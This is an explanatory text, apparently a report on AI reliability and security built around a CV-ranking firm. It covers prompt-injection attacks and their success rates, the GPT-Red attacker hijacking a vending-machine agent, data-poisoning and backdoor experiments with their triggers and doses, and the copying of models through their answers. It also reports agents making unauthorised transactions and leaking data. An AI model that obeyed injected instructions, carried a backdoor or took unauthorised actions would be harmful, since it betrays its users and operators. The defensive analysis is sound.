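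Agents also depend on tools such as databases and search services, so researchers now test them with faulty tools as well. In *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 completed 81% of simulated customer-service tasks under clean conditions, 72% when users were vague or contradictory, and 61% when tools returned faulty results. The two lower figures reflect harsher conditions than average. Wang and colleagues based the kinds of noise on real interaction logs, but tuned the noise to hurt a strong model's performance as much as possible while keeping every task solvable.

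In *Beyond Function Calling*, Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) placed a fault, such as a tool timeout or out-of-date documentation, in each of 1,106 tasks. Every task could still be solved, but the best of twelve models completed only 51%. On a sample of 200 tasks, the faults lowered five models' scores by 35 to 50 points each. Telling a model what was wrong after it had failed recovered 25.5 to 35.5 points, whereas ten more rounds of attempts without that hint recovered only 3.5 to 11.5. The models' usual first response was to call the same tool again, which can fix a timeout but not a renamed field.

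Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, reported more encouraging results on tool faults. They divide accuracy under faults by accuracy without them and cap the result at 1, so a fall from 92% to 84% scores 0.91. When they made tools fail at random with a probability of 20%, most of their 15 models scored close to 1. The results most likely differ because Tian and colleagues put a fault in every task and included some that produce no error message, such as an instruction that loses a detail on its way to the tool. Silent faults can't fully explain the difference, though, because most models in Tian and colleagues' test also failed to cope with visible timeouts and crashes. A claim that an agent copes with tool failures means little unless it specifies the failures and how often they occur.

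Many of the models that Rabanser and colleagues tested still had trouble when a task was reworded or simply repeated. The researchers ran each task five times and scored consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while one that succeeds four times in five scores only 0.36. Consistency was low even among recent models, so if a firm tests its recruitment agent only once, the result may be due to chance. The models were released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and later ones may do better.

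### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on past records from Michigan Medicine, covering 27,697 adults and 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays (7%). The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63. AUC is the chance that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. The model detected 33% of sepsis cases (its sensitivity, or recall) and missed the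 other 1,709, while raising alerts for 18% of all stays. Only 12% of alerts were correct, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Much of the gap between Epic's figure and the researchers' came from what each counted as success. Epic took its cases from billing records and dated the onset of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened. The researchers used a clinical definition and excluded scores generated after treatment began. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition was not the one that mattered to patients.

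Distribution shift also affected the Epic sepsis model's performance. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies and found an AUC of 0.65, with differences between hospitals far too large to be due to chance. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

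Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it in live use at four health systems, over 227,091 patient encounters. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version, which ran silently in the background. The improvement is real, but scores aren't comparable across hospitals. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed one of 37, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, and more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

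Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, found that a model performed well on average but less well for one group of patients. They trained the new version of the model on records from their own Boston-area hospitals and ran it without showing anyone the scores. The AUC was 0.89 over 198,494 encounters, but only 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department, who accounted for 4,328 of the 5,832 sepsis cases. About two-thirds of encounters were emergency visits after which the patient went home. Sepsis was very rare among those patients, and these many easy cases raised the overall AUC. Weekly checks found no drift, though they covered only five and a half months, which is a short time to look for it.

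Measured accuracy also depends on how predictions are counted. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version without local tuning at three other hospitals near Boston. The AUC was 0.86 when each patient was counted once, by their highest score, but 0.62 when every prediction was counted, with 24 false alerts for each true one. The per-patient method relies on hindsight because, for patients with sepsis, it uses only scores from the eight hours before onset, and a nurse who receives an alert doesn't know when onset will be.

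### Remedies and where they fail

Data augmentation means training a model on altered copies of its data, such as CVs with typos or missing headings. It helps with changes that developers can imitate, but training on artificial typos won't help a model assess an unfamiliar certificate. Testing with the same alterations used in training is also weak evidence of robustness. Another option is to clean up the text before it reaches the model. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, this improved accuracy, and combining it with adjustments to the model's probabilities worked better still. On CVs, however, a spelling corrector might change the name of an unknown school to that of a known one.

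With abstention, the system passes cases to a person when the model's confidence is low, so it misses errors the model makes with high confidence. In the calibration example above, the model makes 160 errors on the new country's CVs. If recruiters review every case with a confidence below 90%, they see 64 of those errors and miss the other 96. Abstention requires confidence scores that separate a model's successes from its failures. Rabanser and colleagues found that the confidence stated by recent agents is more accurate on average, but on one of their two benchmarks it has become no better at making this distinction.

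A fallback replaces the system when it stops working. The firm could offer a simple keyword rule, which is crude but predictable, or leave the ranking to recruiters. Recruiters who need five minutes per CV will take about 33 hours to read 400 applications, so the employer should find out beforehand whether it has enough staff. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) recommends checking for a human fallback and spare components, and deliberately causing faults in a realistic copy of the live system. Such a test might show that nobody gets a message when the PDF reader crashes.

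Redundancy depends on components failing independently. If two PDF readers each fail on 5% of CVs for unrelated reasons, both will fail on the same CV only 0.25% of the time. If both rely on the same software library, the figure could be close to 5%. The system also needs a way to decide which reader is right when they disagree.

People who get too many warnings start to ignore them, so hospitals often mute repeat alerts for several hours. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend this for the sepsis model, but note that it can't make the alerts more accurate. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC per prediction fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance, because early false alarms silenced the alerts that would have come just before the onset of sepsis. A remedy therefore needs to be tested together with the system it is applied to.

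When monitoring detects a change, the usual response is to retrain the model on recent data. Retraining requires new labels, which arrive late, and it produces a different model, so the old test results no longer apply. It can also make a feedback loop worse. In the sepsis studies, part of the definition of a case is that a doctor has ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert can prompt a doctor to order both, which makes the patient more likely to count as a case. Wong, Currey and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that sepsis rates did not change when the new version arrived. But the old version had already been sending alerts at all four sites, so the earlier rates may include the same effect.

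Breaking such a loop requires collecting outcomes for some people the system did not select. Suppose an employer interviews the top 50 of 1,000 applicants and adds 10 picked at random from the other 950. Each of the 10 represents 95 people. If two turn out to be suitable, the best estimate is that the system passed over 190 suitable applicants, but with so few interviews the true number could be from about 25 to 530. To learn much, the firm supplying the software would have to pool results from many vacancies and persuade its customers to interview people the software had ranked low.

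## How is resistance to hostile inputs tested?

A test against hostile inputs starts with a threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. An ordinary applicant controls one CV, knows little about the ranking firm's model and usually gets one try. A CV-writing agency is more dangerous, because it could buy a licence for the software, score thousands of drafts and sell whatever works. Both are black-box attackers, who can submit inputs and see at most the outputs. A former employee with a copy of the model would be a white-box attacker, who can also inspect its internal numbers. (Attackers who poison the training data or steal the model need other defences.) Software that resists the applicant may fail against the agency, so a test result means little without its threat model.

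### Accuracy in the worst case

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model get it wrong. In photographs, the change can be too small to see. Suppose a model multiplies each of 1,000 numbers describing an image by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, then adds up the results. If every number changes by 0.1 in a random direction, the effects mostly cancel out, and the total typically moves by about 0.03. An attacker who knows the weights can choose each direction so that every change pushes the total the same way, which moves it by 1. Neural networks are more complicated, but they often respond to small changes in a similar way.

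Robust accuracy is accuracy when every input is changed in the worst way the threat model permits. Suppose the ranking system decides correctly on 92% of CVs, and each of 20 permitted rewordings has an independent 2% chance of turning a correct decision into a wrong one. An attacker who picks one rewording at random lowers accuracy only to about 90%, but one who can try all 20 lowers it to 61%.

Ordinary training adjusts a model to reduce its average loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. Adversarial training reduces the average worst-case loss instead:

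minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over permitted d of L(θ, x + d, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, x for an input, y for the right answer, d for the attacker's change and L for the loss. Developers usually can't find the maximum exactly, so they approximate it with their own attack, repeatedly nudging the input in the direction that raises the loss fastest and pulling it back whenever it leaves the permitted range. Then they adjust the model to do better on the altered inputs. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) called this the most successful empirical defence so far in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

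Testers, like developers, can try only a tiny fraction of the possible hostile inputs. If an applicant can hide any 50 words drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10^200 possible sequences. Robust accuracy measured by attack is an upper limit on the true figure, because a better attacker might find failures that the tester missed.

### Attackers who adapt

Many early defences looked strong only because their inventors had tested them against attacks designed for undefended models. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten published methods for detecting adversarial examples. A year later they and Anish Athalye showed that several other defences had hidden the signal that common attacks follow without removing the weakness. Cohen and colleagues noted that, by 2019, stronger attackers had defeated most defences of this kind.

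Researchers now expect adaptive evaluation, in which the attacker knows about the defence and tailors the attack to it. Some defences for language models, like earlier defences, have held against fixed attacks but failed against adaptive ones. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested five that had kept the success rate of a fixed set of attacks close to zero on an agent built with GPT-4o-mini. Adaptive attacks got through all of them except Progent, which restricts what an agent may do with its tools.

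An adaptive test can still be uninformative if the attack is weak. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), attacks tailored to Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for standard attacks. Tailoring should make attacks more successful, so the lower rate suggests that the tailored attacks were weak. According to the paper, the low rate may reflect the attack as much as the defence.

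### What a certificate proves

An empirical result is a record of how often testers found a successful attack. A certified result is a proof that no attack within stated limits can succeed. In 2019 exact proofs were feasible only for fairly small neural networks, but a method called randomised smoothing works with networks of any size. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes it as the strongest certification method then available.

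Smoothing starts with any classifier and makes many copies of the input, each with different random noise. The smoothed classifier returns the answer that the original classifier gives most often across these copies. The noise follows the normal, bell-shaped distribution with standard deviation σ. Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, A, and pB the probability that it gets the runner-up, B. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed classifier still answers A after any change to the input that is shorter than the radius

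R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number in the input. The inverse-normal function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes 1.28.

The formula comes from the worst case for a change of length r, which moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. The cloud loses the most A answers if the original classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the move, because every copy then moves directly towards it. That boundary lies σ × Φ⁻¹(pA) from the centre of the cloud, since a share pA of the copies falls on the near side. The move reduces this distance, measured in standard deviations, from Φ⁻¹(pA) to Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ. By the same reasoning, the corresponding value for B can rise to at most Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ. A stays ahead as long as its value is larger than B's, which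 is true whenever r is less than R. The formula halves σ because one change can lower A's value and raise B's at the same time.

With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. A change of length 0.3 would leave A with at least 75% of the noisy copies, and a change of length 0.64 could produce a tie. Cohen and colleagues scale each colour value in an image from 0 to 1, so a change of length 0.64 could move a single value by 163 of its 255 steps, or 100 values by 16 steps each. Spread evenly over a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, it would move each value by less than half a step.

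In practice, a tester has to estimate pA by counting. If 90 of 100 noisy copies come out as A, the tester can be 99.9% confident only that pA is at least 0.78, and the certified radius shrinks to 0.38. With 90,000 out of 100,000, it is 0.63. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph. Their classifiers got these results:

| Radius | Correct, with a certificate of at least this radius | Ordinary accuracy of the same classifier |
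|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

A certificate guarantees that the answer is stable, but the answer may still be wrong. The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, and only changes shorter than R. Rotating a photograph slightly can change nearly every pixel value and so exceed R, even though a person sees the same picture. An attacker can also push the vote close enough to a tie that the system declines to answer. Because the tester estimates pA from a sample, the certificate also has a small chance of being false (at most 0.1% per image in this case).

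The biggest obstacle for the ranking firm is that a hidden paragraph isn't a small change in this sense. Distance is also harder to define for text than for photographs, because replacing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Even a certificate for the firm's model would not cover the PDF reader that passes white text to it.

### Instructions and data in one channel

Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives instructions and data as one sequence of text. In the ranking product, this sequence contains the firm's instructions, the employer's vacancy and the applicant's CV. Developers can mark where the CV begins and train the model to treat it only as information, but an attacker may overcome this learned tendency. Engineers solved a similar problem in databases by sending commands and data separately, but current language models have no equally strict separation.

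In direct prompt injection, the user tries to override the developer's instructions. In indirect injection, such as the white text in a CV, the attacker puts an instruction in material that the model will read while working for someone else. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without knowing which ones an agent will read. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) notes that a browser agent is a particularly attractive target because it can click and type much as its user would.

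The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's instruction. An agent that refuses to do anything scores zero, the best possible result, so testers also measure how often the agent completes the user's task with and without an attack. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) also measures the share of cases in which at least one of several attack attempts succeeds.

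Progent's results show why both kinds of measurement matter. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* reports that Progent reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 47.5% to 20.8% in a messaging application and from 56.3% to 28.5% in an office application. It also needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model. An employer might accept the extra calls for an agent that can send job offers, but probably wouldn't for one that books meeting rooms.

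The measured success rate also depends on the number of attempts. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures from February 2026 for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer through its screen. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, eight would have been enough to reach 78.6%. Some situations were evidently much harder to attack than others, so a tester can't calculate the risk from many attempts using the single-attempt rate alone.

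### Results from 2026

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, has built a benchmark from about 1,800 attacks that people submitted in public competitions and that worked against several models. The attacks cover coding, tool use and operating a computer. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that attackers had a 1.0% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts against Claude Fable 5.1, compared with 4.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 9.2% for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies used slightly different sets of attacks and different safeguards, so small differences between one company's results and the other's mean little.

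Fixed tests like this one also become outdated. The Decoder reported 2.0% for Opus 5 on an earlier version of the benchmark. The 4.8% figure comes from a later version with 670 more attacks and nine new scenarios, though Anthropic had also changed how it ran the model.

Anthropic therefore also ran other tests. For the coding and computer tests, Gray Swan optimised an automated attacker on the test scenarios, and it made 200 attempts at each one. The browser test used attacks developed against an older model, with ten attempts per scenario.

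| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, first attacker | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker, with a filter for injected text | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browser | 2.64% | 10 of 110 |
| Browser, with a filter and checks on actions | 0% | 0 of 110 |

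The result for the stronger coding attacker is alarming compared with the 1.0% on the fixed benchmark. Anthropic regards the test as deliberately generous to the attacker, since a real attacker would not know the target so well and might be caught after many attempts. That argument is fair for a single applicant but less reassuring about the CV-writing agency, which can practise on its own copy of the software.

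Every successful attack by the stronger attacker came through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 has a safeguard that passes requests to Opus 4.8 when they seem to involve risky cybersecurity work, and it passed on about 64% of the requests in this test. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. However, Gray Swan trained at least the first attacker against earlier Claude models, which may have made Opus 4.8 an easier target. The safeguard against cybersecurity misuse had made the whole product more vulnerable to another kind of misuse, and a test of Fable 5.1 alone would have missed this.

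OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) also describes an automated attacker, a model trained to attack other models while they learned to resist it. This is adversarial training in which a language model searches for the worst case. GPT-Red found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of a set of scenarios it had not trained on, while human testers found them in 13%. It also took over a live vending-machine agent in OpenAI's office, cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelled another customer's order.

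OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 and later models. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts in OpenAI's internal indirect injection test, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That test uses GPT-Red, so it partly measures how well Astra learned to resist an attacker it had trained with. Gray Swan's 8.5% figure, which counts any success in 15 attempts, is better evidence of how well Astra resists outside attackers. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has acknowledged that developers may never fully solve prompt injection.

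### Limiting the damage

A firm should therefore design its system assuming that some injections will succeed. The most dependable measure is to limit permissions. If the component that reads CVs can only return a score between 0 and 100, a hidden instruction may raise that score, but it can't make the component email anyone. The limit has to be enforced by ordinary software, because an injection might override a limit that exists only in the model's instructions.

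Isolation keeps untrusted text away from the parts of the system that can act. One model could read each CV separately and fill in a form with fixed fields, such as years of experience and type of certificate. A second component would then rank applicants from the forms without seeing the original text. A hidden sentence in a CV could still make the first model enter 40 years of experience, and any free-text field would let instructions through to the second component. But an applicant could no longer use their CV to reveal or alter someone else's.

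Filters add protection without removing capabilities. Anthropic uses one to look for injected instructions in incoming material and another to block dangerous actions. In the coding test, the first filter cut successful attempts by more than three-quarters, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Filters are most useful when an attacker gets few tries or when someone investigates blocked attempts.

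Human confirmation can stop an action that software has allowed. OpenAI gives its agents a written policy on when to ask the user first, and has tested it in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. The policy reduced unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% of cases for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 6.8% to 4.3% for GPT-6 Astra. It did not reduce data leaks by Astra, which were 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. These tests mainly concern an agent's own misjudgements. Because the model has to decide when the policy applies, it is safer for software to block job offers until a recruiter approves them than to rely on the policy. The recruiter also needs to see the full message and its recipient, and to receive few enough requests to read each one properly.

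### Does robustness cost accuracy?

Cohen and colleagues' results suggest that making a classifier more robust can reduce its accuracy on ordinary inputs. Their ImageNet classifier was 67% accurate on ordinary photographs at a noise level of σ = 0.25, 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1. More noise allows the classifier to be certified against larger changes to the input, but destroys more of the picture. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) cites several studies that found an inherent trade-off between robustness and accuracy in smoothed models. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues found in 2019 that adversarially trained networks also tend to be less accurate on ordinary inputs.

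Tsipras and colleagues argued that the conflict between accuracy and robustness can come from the data. Suppose a professional licence, which an employer can verify, predicts suitability correctly 90% of the time, while hundreds of small cues in the wording of a CV together predict it correctly 97% of the time. The most accurate model uses the wording. But applicants can rewrite every sentence, so a model that has to withstand such changes must rely on the licence, which limits its accuracy to 90%. No training method can avoid that loss as long as applicants are free to change the wording.

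Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues replied in 2020 that in common image data sets, pictures of different objects lie further apart than the changes researchers usually allow attackers to make, so a classifier could in principle be both accurate and robust. On this view, current training methods cause the loss of accuracy, and better ones could remove it. The two positions are compatible, since the first describes what can happen with some data and the second describes particular data sets.

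Results from language models provide some support for the optimistic side. OpenAI found that training against GPT-Red did not affect GPT-5.6's normal capabilities or make it refuse more legitimate requests. This is plausible for a hidden instruction to give the top score, because the model can ignore it without losing any useful information about the applicant.

A defence probably does make an agent less useful when its task depends on following instructions from outside. If a recruiter tells an agent to deal with whatever an applicant's email asks for, the agent has to follow the email's instructions to do its job. *AutoDojo* found much higher attack success on tasks that leave the choice of action open, so the firm may have to narrow such tasks. For CV ranking itself, the firm should report accuracy on ordinary CVs alongside accuracy under attack for every version, since a gain in one may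 hide a loss in the other.

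## How are training data, model files and infrastructure protected from tampering and theft?

An applicant who hides text in a CV attacks the finished product. Other attackers target the training data, the downloaded language model, the file that holds the trained model, or the servers that run it. Corrupting any of these can affect every applicant at once, and ordinary tests may not detect the corruption.

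### From collected data to a live service

The ranking firm collects hiring records from its customers and downloads a language model. It trains the model further on those records (fine-tuning), stores the result and runs it for employers. The trained model is essentially a large file of weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its answers.

| Stage | What an attacker could change | What an attacker could take | Main controls |
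|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Hiring records, or web pages that end up in training data | CVs | Records of each item's origin, checks for odd items |
| Pre-trained components | The downloaded model or a software library | Little, if the files are public | Digital signatures, an inventory of components |
| Training | Code, settings or labels | Data and unfinished models | Separate accounts, a second person's approval for changes |
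| Storage | The saved model | The weights | Encryption, few copies, checks that files are unchanged |
| Serving | The live settings, or the firm's instructions to the model | A working copy of the model, through its answers | Query limits, monitoring, tested recovery |

Security controls applied late in a model's development can't repair earlier damage. For example, if a model is trained on corrupt records, encrypting, signing and backing it up won't fix it.

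### Poisoning and backdoors

*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes poisoning that lowers a model's overall performance from poisoning that plants a backdoor. If someone at a customer swaps "hired" and "rejected" in a large share of the training records, the model gets worse for everybody, and the firm will probably notice. A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger. For example, an attacker could add records of successful applicants whose CVs all mention an invented award. The model may learn to give top scores to CVs that mention the award, and a test on ordinary CVs won't reveal this because none of them mention it. A filter for hidden instructions won't catch it either, because an award's name isn't an instruction.

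Attackers can also tamper with data that a supplier collects from the web. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that some large image datasets were lists of web addresses, and that some of the domains had expired. Anyone who bought those domains could have served different images to whoever downloaded the dataset next. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of one 400-million-image dataset.

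### How many documents does a backdoor take?

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the earlier assumption that an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, to poison a language model. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. They trained models of each size on about 20 tokens (fragments of text) per weight, so at that ratio the largest models got more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes at half and double that ratio.

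The researchers inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in each model's training text. Each document started with up to 1,000 characters of genuine text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred tokens of gibberish. If the backdoor worked, the model would write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted the attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50.

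The attack raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but failed with 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 420,000 of 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. Poisoning 0.1% of the tokens would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which matters more to the ranking firm. They fine-tuned an existing model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked, even when the researchers increased the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000. The firm therefore can't rely on its honest customers' records to offset a few hundred false ones.

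The study has important limits. Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a more complex one might take more examples. The largest model was far smaller than today's leading ones. Further training on clean text gradually weakened a second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. The researchers didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the first round of training survives post-training, the later rounds that turn a raw language model into an assistant.

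Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor planted in pretraining data can survive later training on clean data. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download a program from the attacker's website and run it. One trigger was any folder path containing the word "anthropic", which could already exist on a target's computer without the attacker putting it there.

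The largest agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of prompts with this trigger. The two smaller agents did so for 51.9% and 13.1% of prompts. A rare string of symbols, which an attacker would have to plant where the agent reads it, worked on only 10.5% of prompts even with the largest agent. Without a trigger, the agents almost never produced the command, and they did about as well on standard tests as agents built from clean data.

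Hu and colleagues used 100 million poisoned tokens, far more than the earlier study. Their attack still sometimes succeeded with the largest model at a poison share of 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, which is close to the 420,000 that Souly and colleagues used. A small dose can therefore survive post-training, but the 92.7% figure comes from a dose 200 times as large.

### Controls on what comes in

A provenance record states where each item came from, when the firm obtained it and what its hash was. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the code. A list of web images that included hashes would have let users reject any swapped pictures. A hash can't show that a record was true when the firm obtained it, but if one customer's records turn out to be false, the ranking firm can use the provenance record to find them and retrain without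 them.

Cryptographic signing protects files on their way from one organisation to another. An attacker who replaces a model on a download site could also replace its published hash, so the publisher signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the holder of the key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. A signed model may still be unsafe, because its supplier may have unknowingly trained it on poisoned data. Some older file formats can also run hidden programs when someone opens the model, so the firm should prefer formats that store only weights and descriptive data.

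A component inventory lists every model, data set and software library in a product, with its version and source. If someone discovers a flaw in a PDF library, for example, the firm can check within minutes whether its product uses the affected version. The Cyber Resilience Act requires a software inventory for many digital products.

Anomaly checks look for suspicious patterns in the data. Suppose employers normally hire 5% of applicants, but the firm's records show that all 250 applicants with a certain award were hired. A program that compares hiring rates across rare phrases would flag the award. Subtler poisoning is harder to detect. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) based the attack in *Phantom Transfer* on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's text even though the text never mentions it. The attack survived 11 defences applied to the data, including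 one in which another model paraphrased every example. The researchers recommend that developers also inspect the model's internal workings and audit it after training.

### Separated access and recovery

Separating access limits what one person or one stolen password can do. At the ranking firm, the engineer who approves training data shouldn't be able to release a model alone, and the server that reads CVs doesn't need permission to overwrite the model's weights. A firm with six employees will struggle to divide every task, but it can still require two people to approve a release.

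To recover from tampering, a firm has to return to a version of the model that it knows is sound. Suppose false records that create a backdoor enter the training data in March and the firm discovers them in September. If it keeps backups for only three months, every saved model may contain the backdoor. The firm needs older copies, stored where an intruder with administrator rights can't alter them, and the original data in case it has to retrain. It should also practice restoring its backups, because an untested backup may be incomplete.

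### Stealing the weights

A thief who obtains a model's weights can remove its safeguards, run it without paying and practise attacks on it without anyone noticing. In 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, defined five levels of security for model weights. Each level should probably stop a certain strength of attacker:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
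|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading states in their routine operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Leading states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

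RAND's advice includes keeping few copies of the weights, giving few people access to them and restricting how much data can leave the systems that hold them. The last measure works best for large models. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes, which would take about 23 days to copy over a connection limited to 1 megabyte per second. The ranking firm's model might have 8 billion weights, which a thief could copy at the same speed in less than four and a half hours.

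Levels 4 and 5 are for companies whose models a foreign state might want to steal, and RAND judged in 2024 that level 5 was not yet achievable. The ranking firm's weights are less valuable, but its CVs could attract criminals, and any of its engineers could misuse their access. Level 3 would be a sensible aim for the data, even if level 2 is enough for the model.

### Copying a model through its answers

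An attacker can copy a model by querying it, without access to its file. Suppose the ranking score were a weighted sum of 50 features, such as years of experience, plus a constant. The CV-writing agency could get scores for one CV and 50 variants of it, each with a different feature increased by one unit. The difference between each variant's score and the original's would equal that feature's weight, so 51 queries would reveal the formula.

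A neural network has too many weights for this method, but parts of one can still leak. In 2024 Carlini and colleagues recovered a complete layer from two small OpenAI models for less than $20 in queries. More commonly, a copier trains a new model to imitate the original's answers to many inputs, which is called distillation. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, thinks the rise of "adversarial distillation" adds to the danger from models with advanced hacking skills.

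The ranking firm can make copying harder by rounding its scores or showing only the order of applicants. It can also limit how many CVs an account may submit, but a large employer with 50,000 applicants a year needs a generous limit, and a copier can open several accounts. Unusual patterns are a better sign, such as hundreds of CVs that differ by one word. (Queries can also extract personal data, which needs separate tests.)

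### Three security baselines

NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning gives organisations a common vocabulary but imposes no duties. It classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. It covers poisoning, model extraction (copying a model through queries) and, for generative AI, supply chain attacks. It also describes defences and their weaknesses. For the ranking firm, it is most useful for writing a threat model.

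In 2025 ETSI, a European standards organisation, published baseline security requirements for AI that are much closer to a list of tasks. The 13 principles span a system's life from design to disposal and cover most of the controls above, including an inventory of assets, documented data sources, hashes for model components, separate development environments, and recovery plans that account for attacks on AI. The ranking firm could immediately assign these tasks to named employees. But the baseline doesn't specify how strong an attacker the firm must withstand.

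The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI has a security chapter for suppliers of models with systemic risk. Signing the code is voluntary. A supplier that signs must first set a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. The code then lists measures such as encrypting unpublished weights, recording every place they are stored, checking training data for tampering and commissioning outside security reviews. A model is exempt if anyone can already download a more capable one.

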